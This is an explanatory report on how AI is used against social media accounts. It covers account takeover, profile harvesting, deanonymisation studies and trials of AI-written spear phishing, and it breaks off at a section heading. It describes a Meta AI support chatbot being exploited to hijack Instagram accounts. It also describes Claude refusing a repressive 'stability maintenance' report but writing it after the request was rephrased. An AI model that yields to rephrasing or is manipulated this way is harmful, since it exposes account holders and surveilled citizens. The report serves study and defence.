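# The use of AI against social media accounts: account takeover, automated misinformation and profile harvesting

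## What are the three uses of AI against social media accounts?

Attackers use AI against social media accounts mainly to take over other people's accounts, run accounts that spread misinformation, and collect personal data from profiles.

Account takeover, or hijacking, means gaining control of someone else's account without permission. Attackers steal or guess the password, trick the owner into revealing it, or convince the platform that they are the owner. To convince the platform, they use account recovery, the process that lets locked-out users regain access by proving ownership. Recovery is a persistent weakness because it is designed to let in people who do not have the password.

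Automated misinformation is false or misleading content that software produces or spreads. Misinformation can be spread deliberately or by accident, and the deliberate kind is called disinformation. An influence operation is a group's coordinated, deceptive effort to shift opinion, usually through accounts that hide who is behind them. A persona is the invented identity of a fake account.

Profile harvesting means collecting personal data from social media profiles in bulk. Most harvesters scrape, using software that visits pages and copies their contents, much of which users posted publicly. AI also makes attribute inference easy, which means working out facts that people never stated, such as their age or home town, from what they did post.

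### The technology in plain words

The AI in most of these cases is a large language model (LLM), a system trained on huge amounts of text that can write, summarise and follow instructions. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. LLMs let attackers cheaply write fluent messages tailored to each reader. A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered by AI to show a person doing or saying something they did not. Deepfakes matter to account security because some services check identity by face and use a liveness check to test that the face belongs to a live person in front of the camera.

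A social bot is an account that software runs, fully or partly. Definitions vary, and *Online Influence Campaigns* (2025), a review of research on the subject, uses "social bot" only for fully automated accounts and calls partly automated ones cyborgs. Bots are much older than LLMs, and many do nothing more complex than like and repost.

The basic defense is multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof besides the password, often a code from a phone. MFA with exactly two proofs is called 2FA. It stops a thief who has only the password, but its strength depends on the second proof. Codes sent by text message are weak because of the SIM swap, an attack in which criminals link the victim's phone number to a SIM card they control and receive the victim's calls and messages (IRS, the US tax agency, *U.K. citizen sentenced to five years for cybercrime offenses*, 2023). A passkey,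 a login key stored on the user's device, works only on the genuine site, so a fake login page cannot collect it.

### How the three uses connect

Phishing messages try to trick people into giving up credentials, money or data. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, which requires facts about them. If someone posts about a new job at a named firm, for example, an attacker can write a believable message that appears to come from that firm's payroll office. If the message works, the attacker gains an account whose followers already trust its owner. Because people are more likely to believe a scam or propaganda from a friend than from a stranger, *A Survey of Social Cybersecurity* (2025) counts the victim's contacts among those harmed by a hijacking. The attacker can also use the account's private messages for further phishing.

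Each use also occurs alone. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (this week in security, 2026) reports that attackers took over the accounts in 2026 through a flaw in Meta's AI support chatbot, without having to fool any account owners. People who run influence operations can register new accounts or buy old ones instead of taking them over. Harvested data may go to a stalker or data broker who never tries to log in to anyone's account. Evidence that AI helps with one step therefore doesn't show that it helps with the others. For example, an attacker with a perfect message may still be stopped by multi-factor authentication.

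### Why accounts are worth stealing

Established accounts can be sold because they come with an audience. In *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts*, Beluri, Stivala and colleagues (2024) counted 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 open marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $157 overall, and ranged by platform from $14 for a Facebook account to $759 for a YouTube channel.

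The $64 million total is somewhat suspect because sellers can ask any price, and fewer than 1% of the listings, 345 in all, made up $38 million of it. On Fameswap, one of the largest of these markets, the average disclosed sale was $731 and the average asking price was $5,400, though cheap accounts may be over-represented among public sales.

There is better evidence about what buyers do with an audience. Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025), in *Chameleon Channels*, followed 4,641 YouTube channels listed for sale on Fameswap. YouTube gives every channel a permanent identifier, so the researchers could track a channel after it changed its name and subject. Over about five months, 1,024 of the channels took on a new identity. Together these had more than 193 million subscribers, who mostly stayed. The channels kept gaining subscribers after the change, and on average they grew faster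 than listed channels that had kept their identity. Just over half (545) then posted material on subjects that YouTube's policies regulate, chiefly politics, news, religion and money. The researchers did not check whether any of it was false.

One channel in the sample had 1.19 million subscribers and posted videos of entertaining facts, made mostly with AI tools. It then became a political news channel, with no trace of its earlier identity. Titles and descriptions indicated AI-generated material on 11% of the channels with new identities and 2% of a comparison group of ordinary channels, though this method probably misses some of it. These channels had been sold, and many sellers may well have built them honestly. A hijacker gets the same audience without paying for it, but usually for a shorter time, because the owner will complain.

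Attackers can also use stolen private messages and images for blackmail. Joseph O'Connor, the British hacker whose sentencing the IRS announced, used a SIM swap to get into a public figure's Snapchat account in 2019. He and his associates took private images and threatened to publish them unless the victim posted messages promoting O'Connor's online persona. A year later they took over a TikTok account with millions of followers the same way, and he used it to promote himself.

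Access to one account can also give access to others. Many sites let users log in with a social media account instead of a separate password. Email accounts matter even more because, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2021), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, whoever controls an email address can reset the password of nearly every service its owner signed up for with it.

### The market in usernames

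Attackers sometimes take over an account for its username. Only one person on a platform can be @food, and short or common words are scarce enough that people collect them. Since 2017 the trade in these names has centred on OGUsers, a forum whose members have sold many stolen accounts even though its rules forbid it. Facebook put the price of a username that is an ordinary word of two to four letters at $5,000 to $40,000, according to CyberScoop's *Facebook, TikTok, Twitter go after ‘OGUsers’ members who traffic hacked accounts*.

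Buyers and sellers on such a forum have good reason to distrust one another, so trusted middlemen hold the money until the account changes hands, usually for a 5% fee. KrebsOnSecurity used leaked forum messages to find two bitcoin wallets that one middleman had used. The wallets had recorded more than 6,700 transactions totalling 243 bitcoins, or about $8.5 million at the February 2021 price. Bitcoin was much cheaper when many of those deals took place, so buyers paid less than that.

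Thieves took usernames through hacking, SIM swaps, extortion and "swatting", making a false emergency call to send armed police to the victim's home. A Tennessee man died of a heart attack during one such call in 2020 after refusing to give up his username. In February 2021, Facebook, TikTok and Twitter acted together against OGUsers members, and Facebook suspended about 400 Instagram accounts.

X, formerly Twitter, has since begun selling usernames itself, opening a marketplace for inactive ones in October 2025. Engadget reported in *X's handle marketplace will sell some 'rare' usernames for millions of dollars* that prices for rare usernames ran from $2,500 to over seven figures. X now gives the typical range as five to seven figures. Buyers get a licence that X can revoke, and they may not resell. The official market might draw some buyers away from thieves, but it also publicises how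 much a good username is worth.

### The 2020 Twitter hijacking

One attack involved all of these motives, and no part of it required AI. On July 15, 2020, attackers phoned a small number of Twitter employees and tricked them into giving up their login details. Twitter called this social engineering, which means manipulating people into doing things or disclosing confidential information. According to a researcher who worked with the FBI on the case, the callers used information from LinkedIn and other public sources to pass as Twitter staff, so the attack also included profile harvesting, done by hand.

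Twitter's *An update on our security incident* (2020) reports that the attackers used internal support tools to target 130 accounts. They tweeted from 45, opened the private messages of 36 and downloaded the full data of seven. Some of the employees who fell for the calls had no power over accounts, but their logins let the attackers learn how the company worked, which helped them deceive colleagues who did. Twitter's own two-factor login did not keep the attackers out, and two-factor login on the targeted accounts did not help because the support tools could override it. The weakness was that so many people could reset an account. Current and former employees estimated that as many as 1,500 staff and contractors had access to such tools. Twitter's first remedy was to cut that access sharply.

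The hijacked accounts included those of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and Apple. The scammers used them to promise to double any bitcoin that followers sent in. The Justice Department's *Three Individuals Charged For Alleged Roles In Twitter Hack* put the proceeds at over $100,000, from more than 400 transfers, though the usual figure is about $110,000. Part of that may have been the scammers' own money, a common trick to make a scheme look popular. The exchange Coinbase said it had blocked a further 1,000 or so payments, worth $280,000. Most of the accounts had at least a million followers, so very few of those who could have seen the offer fell for it. The hackers also offered access for sale, and O'Connor agreed to pay $10,000 for a single account.

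The three people first charged were 22, 19 and 17. They took over accounts by telephoning employees, which is a reason to be cautious about claims that AI has transformed account theft. AI might plausibly reduce the labour involved, since somebody had to look up each employee and then make each call.

### Four kinds of evidence

Most of what anyone knows about AI's part in such attacks comes from controlled experiments, threat reports, breach notices and crime statistics.

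Only an experiment can isolate the effect of AI. Researchers send AI-written messages to one group and human-written messages to a comparable group, so they can attribute any difference in clicks to the writing. Experiments are less realistic than actual attacks because ethics rules keep researchers from stealing real accounts. They count clicks instead, and a click does not always lead to a takeover. The results also apply only to the model tested, which may be obsolete by the time the researchers publish. Even a good experiment cannot show how many criminals use the technique.

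Some of the most direct evidence of real use comes from threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they found and stopped. An AI company can see what an attacker asked its model to do, but it chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders can rarely check them. It also sees only its own service, so its records will not include a criminal who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer.

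Breach notices are narrower and more exact. Many laws require a company to tell the people affected, and often a regulator, when someone has accessed their data. Meta's notice on the Instagram takeovers gives the number of people affected (at least 20,225), a start date, the cause and the types of data exposed, but Meta could not say what, if anything, the hijackers had looked at. Early figures can also change. Three days after the 2020 hijacking, Twitter believed that the attackers had downloaded the data of up to eight accounts, but by the end of the month it put the number at seven. Notices are good evidence of how attackers got in and roughly how many people they reached, but seldom contain much about who the attackers were or what tools they used.

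Crime statistics have the widest coverage because they combine victims' reports from a whole country. The US Federal Trade Commission, for instance, recorded $2.7 billion in reported losses to scams that began on social media between January 2021 and June 2023. The true sum is higher because many victims never report their losses. A larger problem for measuring AI's role is that victims usually do not know whether a person or a model wrote the message. Even if losses doubled after LLMs became widely available, it would be impossible to tell from the totals alone whether AI had caused all of the increase or none of it.

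## How is profile data harvested, and what can AI infer from it?

Attackers get profile data by copying what people post, stealing private records, and inferring facts that appear in neither. Copying and stealing are old methods that AI has mostly made faster, but it has changed inference much more. Extracting facts from free text and photographs used to require a human reader, and an LLM can now turn them into a table of ages, employers and home towns for very little money.

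### Copying and stealing

Scraping works on public pages because a program can read whatever a visitor can, and much faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the maker of the Claude models, describes an operation that scraped more than 500 social media channels to build profiles of people inside Iran. Anthropic linked it to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin Organization. The operators sorted their targets by city, age, occupation, political alignment and arrest history, probably to tailor messages to each group.

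Stolen records hold details that people kept off their profiles. A French-speaking criminal described in the same report had merged several stolen French datasets into a searchable service. One of these datasets held about 400,000 records from a telecom company, including bank account details. None of this data came from social media, but someone could look up a name from a public profile in a service like that and learn much more than the profile shows.

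Stolen databases usually arrive in neat columns, which criminals could search without any AI. Posts don't, and that is where LLMs matter.

### Inferring facts from text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about always having to wait to make a hook turn at a junction on the way to work. The comment contains no place name, so a keyword search for one would miss it. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, worked out that the writer came from Melbourne, a city known for hook turns. Much of the later work builds on the paper's experiment.

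The researchers spent about 112 hours reading 520 Reddit profiles, with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016, and labelling them for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. They then gave the comments to nine LLMs and compared the answers with the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of. GPT-4 did best, matching 85.5% of the labels with its first guess and 95.2% within three guesses. A small Llama 2 model from Meta matched 51%. The researchers estimated that the LLMs were 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human readers.

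GPT-4's overall accuracy of 85.5% is slightly inflated by the labels for sex, which made up more than a quarter of the total and which random guessing would get half right. GPT-4 got 97.8% of those labels right, but only 62.5% of the labels for income. Its 86.2% accuracy for location is more impressive, because it had to name a place without a list of options.

The answer key also consists of facts that the researchers could work out for themselves, so a high score means that the model's answers matched those of careful human readers, who may have been wrong about the person. The comments came from 381 Reddit forums that the researchers picked because people tend to reveal personal details there, so the average user probably gives away less. On the other hand, the human readers could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine, while the models could do neither.

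Removing obvious clues from comments gave only limited protection. Staab and colleagues used a commercial anonymisation tool to delete names, places, dates and numbers, but GPT-4 still identified the writer's location about 55% of the time. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points where the writer had stated the fact outright, but by only 8 points for the inferences that human readers had found hardest. The tool deletes words that name a fact but leaves indirect clues, such as regional slang or a local habit.

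The same team tested a more active kind of harvesting, in which a chatbot makes pleasant conversation while secretly steering the user towards revealing their age, sex and home town. It guessed these correctly 59% of the time over 224 conversations. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the victims, so it is unclear how well this would work on real people.

Scores on this kind of test have changed little since 2023. *GraphProfiler* (2026) inferred 86.7% of attributes correctly on a set of invented users and 84.6% on another dataset. These datasets differ from the one used in 2023, so the similar scores don't show whether models have improved. *GraphProfiler* also cites the posts behind each inference. Deleting the cited posts lowered its accuracy far more than deleting the same number at random, which suggests that a worried user could remove a few revealing posts and keep the rest. The citations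 would also let an investigator check a finding before acting on it.

### Inferring facts from photographs

Working out where a photo was taken once required expertise and manual effort, according to *GEO-Detective* (2025), which tested an LLM agent (a model that can use tools and work through several steps by itself) on the task. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025) found that models were poor at locating generic street scenes but 61% accurate on images resembling social media content. This is bad for privacy, because the images most like people's own photos were easier to locate.

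AI can infer more from a whole profile than from any one picture. In *What Your Posts Reveal*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) created 50 fictional users with 500 posts and 1,569 images containing clues to 781 private facts. The posts stated 8% of the facts outright. For 63%, the clues were spread over several posts, such as a restaurant in one, a commuter station in another and a delivery screenshot showing the corner of a map in a third. A model that saw only the text recovered 34% of the facts at some level of detail. One that also looked at the images, post by post, recovered 49%. The researchers' agent, which kept a list of guesses and checked them against later posts and web searches, recovered 71%.

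Counting facts gives "lives in Shanghai" as much credit as an exact address, so Peng and colleagues devised a second score. They rate each inferred fact for precision, *g*, from 0 to 1, and for sensitivity, *s*, from 1 to 5, then divide the sum of *g* × *s* over all the facts by the sum of *s*. An agent would score 1 only if it found every fact in full detail. Their agent scored 0.55, and the best rival scored 0.44. Without the step that checked evidence, their agent recovered slightly more facts (74%), but its score fell to 0.50 because more of its answers were vague or concerned unimportant things.

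We can't tell from these figures how much real profiles reveal. An AI model invented the users, wrote the posts and hid the clues, so the figures only measure how many of those planted clues were found. A real user may leave no clues, or may post for ten years rather than ten times.

### Putting a name to an account

Many people rely on a pseudonym to protect their identity online. Deanonymisation links such an account to the real person, or to another of their accounts. A few facts can be enough, since ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans. In the 2000s, researchers showed that they could match anonymised Netflix ratings to public film reviews. That attack needed orderly data, and such attacks also take expertise and engineering, which *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) describes as a practical barrier that LLM agents can lower.

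Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, had four cooperating agents collect a pseudonymous user's posts and extract personal facts. The researchers then searched LinkedIn by hand to see whether those facts identified anyone. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, automated the identification step as well.

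Their results are reported as recall, the share of findable people whom the attack correctly finds, and precision, the share of its answers that are right. An attacker can usually raise precision by not answering when unsure, but this lowers recall.

In the most direct test, the researchers used 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and handles from the profiles and gave an agent with web access a summary of what was left. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the others, which is 67% recall at 90% precision. This cost $1 to $4 per person. On two smaller groups of Reddit users, recall was between 25% and 52%.

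They also ran the search in the other direction, as a stalker might, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When they adjusted the system so that 99% of its answers were right, it found 45% of the people, while a version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

People who write little are much harder to identify. Lermen and colleagues tried to match Reddit users' posts in the main film forum with the same users' posts in smaller film forums. Recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%. At 90% precision, recall ranged from 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places to 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

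### How far the tests resemble real use

In most of these tests every target had an account waiting to be found. A real attacker doesn't know that. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect:

Precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of targets who have an account in the pool. Among those targets, T is the share the attack matches to the right account, and M is the share it matches to the wrong one. F is the share of targets without an account in the pool for whom the attack still names someone. Suppose an attack has a T of 50%, an M of 2% and an F of 1%. If all the targets are in the pool, 96% of its answers are right. If only one in a hundred is, the figure drops to 33%, and most of the accounts it names belong to unrelated people. The attacker can compensate by answering only when very sure. The researchers estimated that even if only one target in 10,000 had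 a match, their system could still find about 9% of those who did, with 90% of its answers correct.

The people in the test had linked their forum accounts to LinkedIn, so they weren't hiding. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may therefore be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other profiles. They may be right, but precision also depends on π, which nobody knows for a real forum.

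*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) provides the best check on all this because it tests the attack on both artificial and real material. For the artificial material, Wen and Li had an LLM write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, then removed direct identifiers. The five best of 15 model set-ups named the right person 47% to 48% of the time. In six set-ups, the claims that the model marked as high-confidence were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker could discard the doubtful answers without checking any. Three models that anyone can download named 15% to 28% of the people from their training data alone, without web search.

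Wen and Li also tested real material, 1,250 interviews that Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. This is lower than the 48% for the artificial set partly because they had no answer key and could count only the matches they managed to confirm. But everyone in the artificial set had a public web page about them, and most people presumably have much less, so the 3.4% seems a better guide to the risk for an ordinary person. It still means that 43 people were identified who had good reason to think they were anonymous. Scientists were identified more often. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 who had talked about their past research in the same collection, and judged that their agent had named nine correctly and two wrongly.

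The newest method needs no search. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) gave models a single piece of writing and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. It also identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews for a 2020 machine learning conference, though the reviews had never been public. Accuracy depended on how much of a person's writing had been in the model's training data. The danger is therefore greatest for people who have published a lot, and a new pseudonym may offer them little cover. A username is not a legal name, but for many heavy users it would be easy to get from one to the other.

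### Documented misuse

Governments and their contractors account for most of the published cases of AI-assisted profiling.

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes banning 16 accounts belonging to two linked units, which it associates with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit used Claude to build a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and harvested users' identities from major social networks in bulk. Users who trust an extension with broad permissions let it read the pages they open while logged in, including pages that no outside scraper could reach. They can limit this risk by installing few extensions and granting them few permissions. The other unit analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Both units' findings went into a shared case system where a person's file held their national ID, beliefs, criminal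 record and social media accounts.

Claude refused the units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but complied with many requests to write the surveillance software. A request for code often looks harmless when the user doesn't state its purpose.

An operator in China had Claude score news articles and social media content by political sensitivity and write briefings on them for officials. Some briefings recommended enforcement action. Anthropic believes with medium confidence that the operator was a government contractor. The system handled 15 to 30 or more articles a day, a volume one diligent person could have read. The operation was notably routine, with a manual, fixed terminology and a daily schedule.

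In another Chinese case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest, but wrote much the same report after the user rephrased the request. The report named ten private citizens to target for "control", with measures that included coercive summonses and close monitoring of their movements and communications.

Some operators looked for people who could be pressured. One, which Anthropic considers aligned with the Chinese government, used its own software to extract conversations in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. It then had Claude turn them into profiles of people in Syria who might be open to recruitment against Uyghur fighters there. The operator looked for money trouble, disillusionment and relatives still living in Xinjiang. No experiment has tested how well models do this kind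 of attribute inference.

A commercial surveillance firm, apparently the Israeli-Singaporean company S2T, was building a platform that used Claude to infer each author's location, demographic group and political leanings from batches of about 25 posts, with a confidence rating. Anthropic banned the account while the project was still a pilot.

The earlier cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) are less serious. One user, possibly connecting from China, wanted help with project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". It would supposedly scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content, on behalf of a government client. The user didn't use ChatGPT for any monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any government had used the tool. Other users asked who was funding an X account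 critical of the Chinese government, and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question. OpenAI saw these cases as individual rather than institutional use of its product.

The users in OpenAI's October 2025 report were drafting proposals, while many of those in Anthropic's report eleven months later were running working systems. The two reports are weak evidence of a trend, because each company picked its own most notable cases. Neither report gives the rate at which the models were wrong about the people they profiled. Such errors matter more in a security service's files than in an experiment, because a false match can send the police to the wrong address.

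### Was the data already public?

One can object that little of this is new, since the posts were public and a patient investigator could always have read them. The researchers largely agree that the capability is not new. Lermen and colleagues write that their models use the same signals a skilled investigator would notice. On this view, the person who posted the clue made the mistake, and AI merely reads it.

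Nobody used to read through all these public posts because it took too much work, a protection that Lermen and colleagues call "practical obscurity". Using AI, at $1 to $4 per person, an attacker could try to identify 100,000 forum users for between $100,000 and $400,000. Human readers in Staab and colleagues' study needed about 13 minutes per profile just to note down the attributes. At that speed, 100,000 profiles would take more than 21,000 hours, or roughly a decade of full-time work, before anyone had started looking for names.

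AI changes more for some attackers than for others. A stalker with one target was always willing to spend hours on the search, but no longer needs to know how to work out where a photo was taken from the street furniture in it. A security service already had people to read profiles, and AI lets it investigate more targets. Anthropic describes a Chinese religious affairs unit that once comprised many teams of analysts and now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office. The biggest change is for people who were never worth an investigator's time, which is nearly everyone. It is now practical for a criminal to search their profiles for personal details to use in phishing.

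The objection also depends on the data being public, and much of it wasn't. The Iranian extension took identities through people's browsers, the WhatsApp messages came from group chats, and the conference reviews that Iyyer tested had never been published. It is also odd to call an inferred fact public when the person never stated it and may not know it can be worked out.

People also could not have weighed this risk when they wrote. The comments in the Reddit experiment date from 2016 or earlier, when the likely reader was another member of the forum. The users can delete their comments now, but not from the copies others have made.

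## Does AI make phishing based on a person's profile more effective?

Personal details make phishing more effective, as researchers showed years before AI could write a convincing message. AI has clearly made those details cheaper to use. In the best-known trial, AI-written emails did about as well as a human expert's. Each AI-written email cost a few cents, while the expert's took half an hour to write. There is much less evidence that AI writes better phishing emails than a skilled person would from the same profile.

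### A friend's name

In a classic 2005 experiment, described in *Social Phishing*, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues (2007) identified the friends of Indiana University students from public social network pages, then emailed students aged 18 to 24 under the name of one of their friends. The email linked to a site that asked for their university password, at a web address that clearly didn't belong to the university. A comparison group got the same message from an invented person with a university email address.

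The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the student entered a working password, which they checked without storing it. Messages under the invented stranger's name succeeded with 16% of students, and messages under a friend's name with 72%. Summation's *social phishing … be very scared* (2007), a blog post on the paper, gives the counts as 15 of 94 and 349 of 487. Only the sender differed, so the friend's name alone multiplied the success rate by 4.5.

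Both rates are probably higher than they would be among students in general, because the researchers chose targets who had disclosed a lot about themselves. The university address may also have made the stranger more believable. A familiar name was still effective in a further test, where a coding error sent 260 students a message that was addressed to someone else and appeared to come from the recipient. Of these students, 139 (53%) entered their passwords.

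The attack worked because anyone could put any name on an email, and many students didn't know this. Some were convinced that the researchers had broken into their email accounts. The attack needed one fact about each person, which a simple program could collect. This raises the question of how much the far richer profiles that AI can now build would add.

### SNAP_R

John Seymour and Philip Tully of the security firm ZeroFOX had a machine write the messages as well. They released their tool, SNAP_R, at the Black Hat security conference in August 2016 (The Register, 2016). The accompanying paper, *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016), describes a neural network that wrote tweets on a subject the target often posted about and added a link. Its English was poor by the standards of today's LLMs, but Seymour and Tully argued that Twitter users were used to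 broken English.

Seymour and Tully tested personalised phishing tweets written by AI on 90 people and reported a click rate of between 30% and 66%. According to their conference slides, 27 clicks (30%) came through Twitter's own link service and the others came from unknown sources that may have been bots, so the lower figure is safer. The researchers compared their results with click rates of 5% to 14% for bulk phishing and 45% for spear phishing by hand, but those figures came from other people's studies. They had no comparison group that received generic tweets, and all 90 targets had used the hashtag #cat.

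SNAP_R also competed against a person for two hours. The person reached about 200 targets and got 49 clicks (about 25%), while SNAP_R reached 819 and got 275 (about 34%), though bots may have inflated both rates. Most of SNAP_R's lead came from volume, since it would have got about 200 clicks even at the person's click rate. The person was also pasting the same messages repeatedly, so the contest is weak evidence of how SNAP_R would compare with careful spear phishing. Setting an account to private was a simple defence, because SNAP_R could not then read its posts.

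### AI against human experts

In 2023, Fredrik Heiding of Harvard and his colleagues began testing LLMs against experts. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues), they recruited 112 people around a university and sent each one an email with a Starbucks offer. GPT-4 wrote some of the emails, and people wrote others using the V-Triad, a set of rules for making phishing credible and relevant. Everyone got the same theme, so the trial tested writing much more than the use of personal data.

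Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) added profiles of the recipients in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Of the 101 participants, 51 were assigned to get AI-written emails. For each of the 51, an AI agent searched the web and summarised what it found, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email from the summary. The summaries were accurate and useful in 88% of cases, thin in 8%, and about the wrong person in 4%. The other participants got emails written without this research.

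| Email | Clicked, 2023 trial (112 people) | Clicked, 2024 trial (101 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phishing | 19–28% | 12% |
| Human expert | 69–79% | 54% |
| AI alone | 30–44% | 54% |
| AI combined with human expertise | 43–81% | 56% |

The researchers concluded that AI had caught up with human experts within a year, but the table supports this less well than it seems to. The gap closed partly because the experts did worse in 2024, with a different email. The AI's instructions in 2024 also included established persuasion techniques, which only the combined group had in 2023. That group's click rate was 43% to 81%, a range that includes the AI's 54% in 2024, so the models may not have improved at all.

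The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each, and the 2024 percentages correspond to 3, 13, 14 and 14 people. The margin of error on the difference between the AI and the expert is therefore about 28 percentage points either way. The trial does show convincingly that both were more effective than ordinary phishing.

Participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and did not know that the study was about phishing. They were therefore expecting something like a relevant offer from a stranger, which probably raised the click rates. However, only 60 of the 101 showed any sign of activity after signing up, so the rate among people who read their email may have been higher.

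The individual profiles added little in this study. The expert sent the whole group a single email inviting students from any field to join a research project, and it did as well as the emails that the AI had tailored to each person. If an attacker knows that the targets are all students, one email written for students may be enough. Heiding and colleagues expect the shared email to do worse with a larger and more mixed audience, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

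*Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal publication of the 2024 trial, with the same click rates, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

### What each email costs

AI phishing is worrying more because it saves attackers time and money than because of its click rates. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write the email by hand, but under three minutes when a person checked an AI draft. The fully automated version cost about four cents in AI fees.

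Their estimate of a phisher's profit comes down to this:

Profit per hour = (p × q × m − C) / t − w

Here p is the chance that the target clicks, q the chance that a click leads to money, and m the amount gained. C is the fixed cost per email, t the hours of human time each email takes, and w the hourly wage the phisher could earn elsewhere. The researchers set m at $136 and q at a middle estimate of 2.35%. An AI email then brings in 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72, less five cents in costs. At one minute per email, the phisher earns about $100 an hour, $66 more than the average American wage of $34.55. The expert's email brings in about the same but takes half an hour to produce, so the expert earns $31 an hour less than in an ordinary job.

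These estimates depend on q, and nobody has reliable data on it. The researchers took their values from the sales rates of legitimate online marketing, and they left out the time it takes to turn a click into money. At their lowest value, 0.6%, even AI phishing pays less than an average American job, but more than an average Russian one. Building the system would cost about $16,000, so a phisher on Russian wages would need roughly 10,000 targets to break even at the middle value of q. The estimates suggest that AI is profitable for large campaigns, but they are of little use for judging attacks on one particular account.

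### A trial with 7,700 people

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (2026), Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a trial with 7,700 participants, far more than Heiding and colleagues had. Starting with only an email address, their system searched for information about the person and had an LLM write a tailored message. The personalised emails got nearly three times as many clicks as generic ones and cost about three US cents each, according to the security company Phishing Tackle.

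Its size makes this much stronger evidence than the trials with about 100 people. However, it measures the value of personalisation, not whether an LLM personalises better than a person. The details were mostly the sort of facts found on company websites, such as a job title and an employer, so the trial is weaker evidence of what an attacker gains from someone's social media posts.

An attacker can also get about a threefold increase in clicks by choosing a better story. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) lists a field experiment in which researchers sent imitation phishing emails to 7,225 undergraduates. On average 13.3% clicked, but 37.3% clicked on a warning about their course registration. The sender of such a warning needs to know only that the recipient is a student.

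### The Instagram study

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, May 2026) tested phishing emails written from people's Instagram posts. The researchers chose 200 accounts at random from a pool of 10,000 public profiles, collected up to 20 posts from each (3,268 in all) and had an LLM describe the pictures. Five models then wrote emails that combined a kind of manipulation, such as a tempting offer, a false alarm or a show of romantic interest, with a detail from the person's posts, such as a hobby or a birthday.

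The models could decline to write when the posts contained too little information. They produced 17,916 emails in total, from 1,423 by Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to 5,045 by Gemma 7B, a small Google model that anyone can download. Each email cost less than a cent. The researchers sent none of them.

They concluded that an attacker needs only 10 to 15 posts per person. They relied mainly on entropy, a measure of how varied the wording is:

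H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each distinct word's share of all the words the user has posted so far. Dividing H by log₂ n, where n is the number of distinct words, gives a score between 0 and 1 that can be compared between users. The score rose steeply over the first three posts and levelled off after the fifth. By the tenth, another post changed it by less than 0.01.

Entropy is a poor measure of how much an attacker learns, because a post that announces a new employer would barely change it. The researchers also counted names of people, places and organisations that had not appeared before, and each further post still added about 0.6 of them. A better argument that a small number of posts is enough is that the emails typically used only one or two facts about the person, which a handful of posts could supply.

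The researchers compared the emails with 6,000 real phishing messages from the database of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body that collects reports of phishing. LLMs classed 3,937 of these messages as spear phishing. Three LLMs then answered yes-or-no questions about every email, real or AI-written, and the majority answer counted. No model judged emails it had written. Depending on the model that wrote them, 75% to 92% of the AI emails contained personal details, against 8.6% of the real ones. The sender seemed credible in 57% to 88% of the AI emails and 15.4% of the real ones.

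The 8.6% is a strange result for emails that the researchers had selected for being targeted and personalised, and it suggests that most were closer to ordinary phishing. The emails also came from reports, so phishing good enough to go unnoticed would be missing. The comparison is therefore between AI spear phishing and a fairly weak sample of human work. A fairer test would have given a human expert the same Instagram profiles.

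Two people checked 150 of the AI emails, and the LLM judges agreed with them on 97.75% of the answers, so relying on LLMs as judges is less of a problem than it sounds. But the questions were only about whether an email has certain features, such as a named sender, and an email can have all of them without deceiving anyone.

### What the suspicion ratings show

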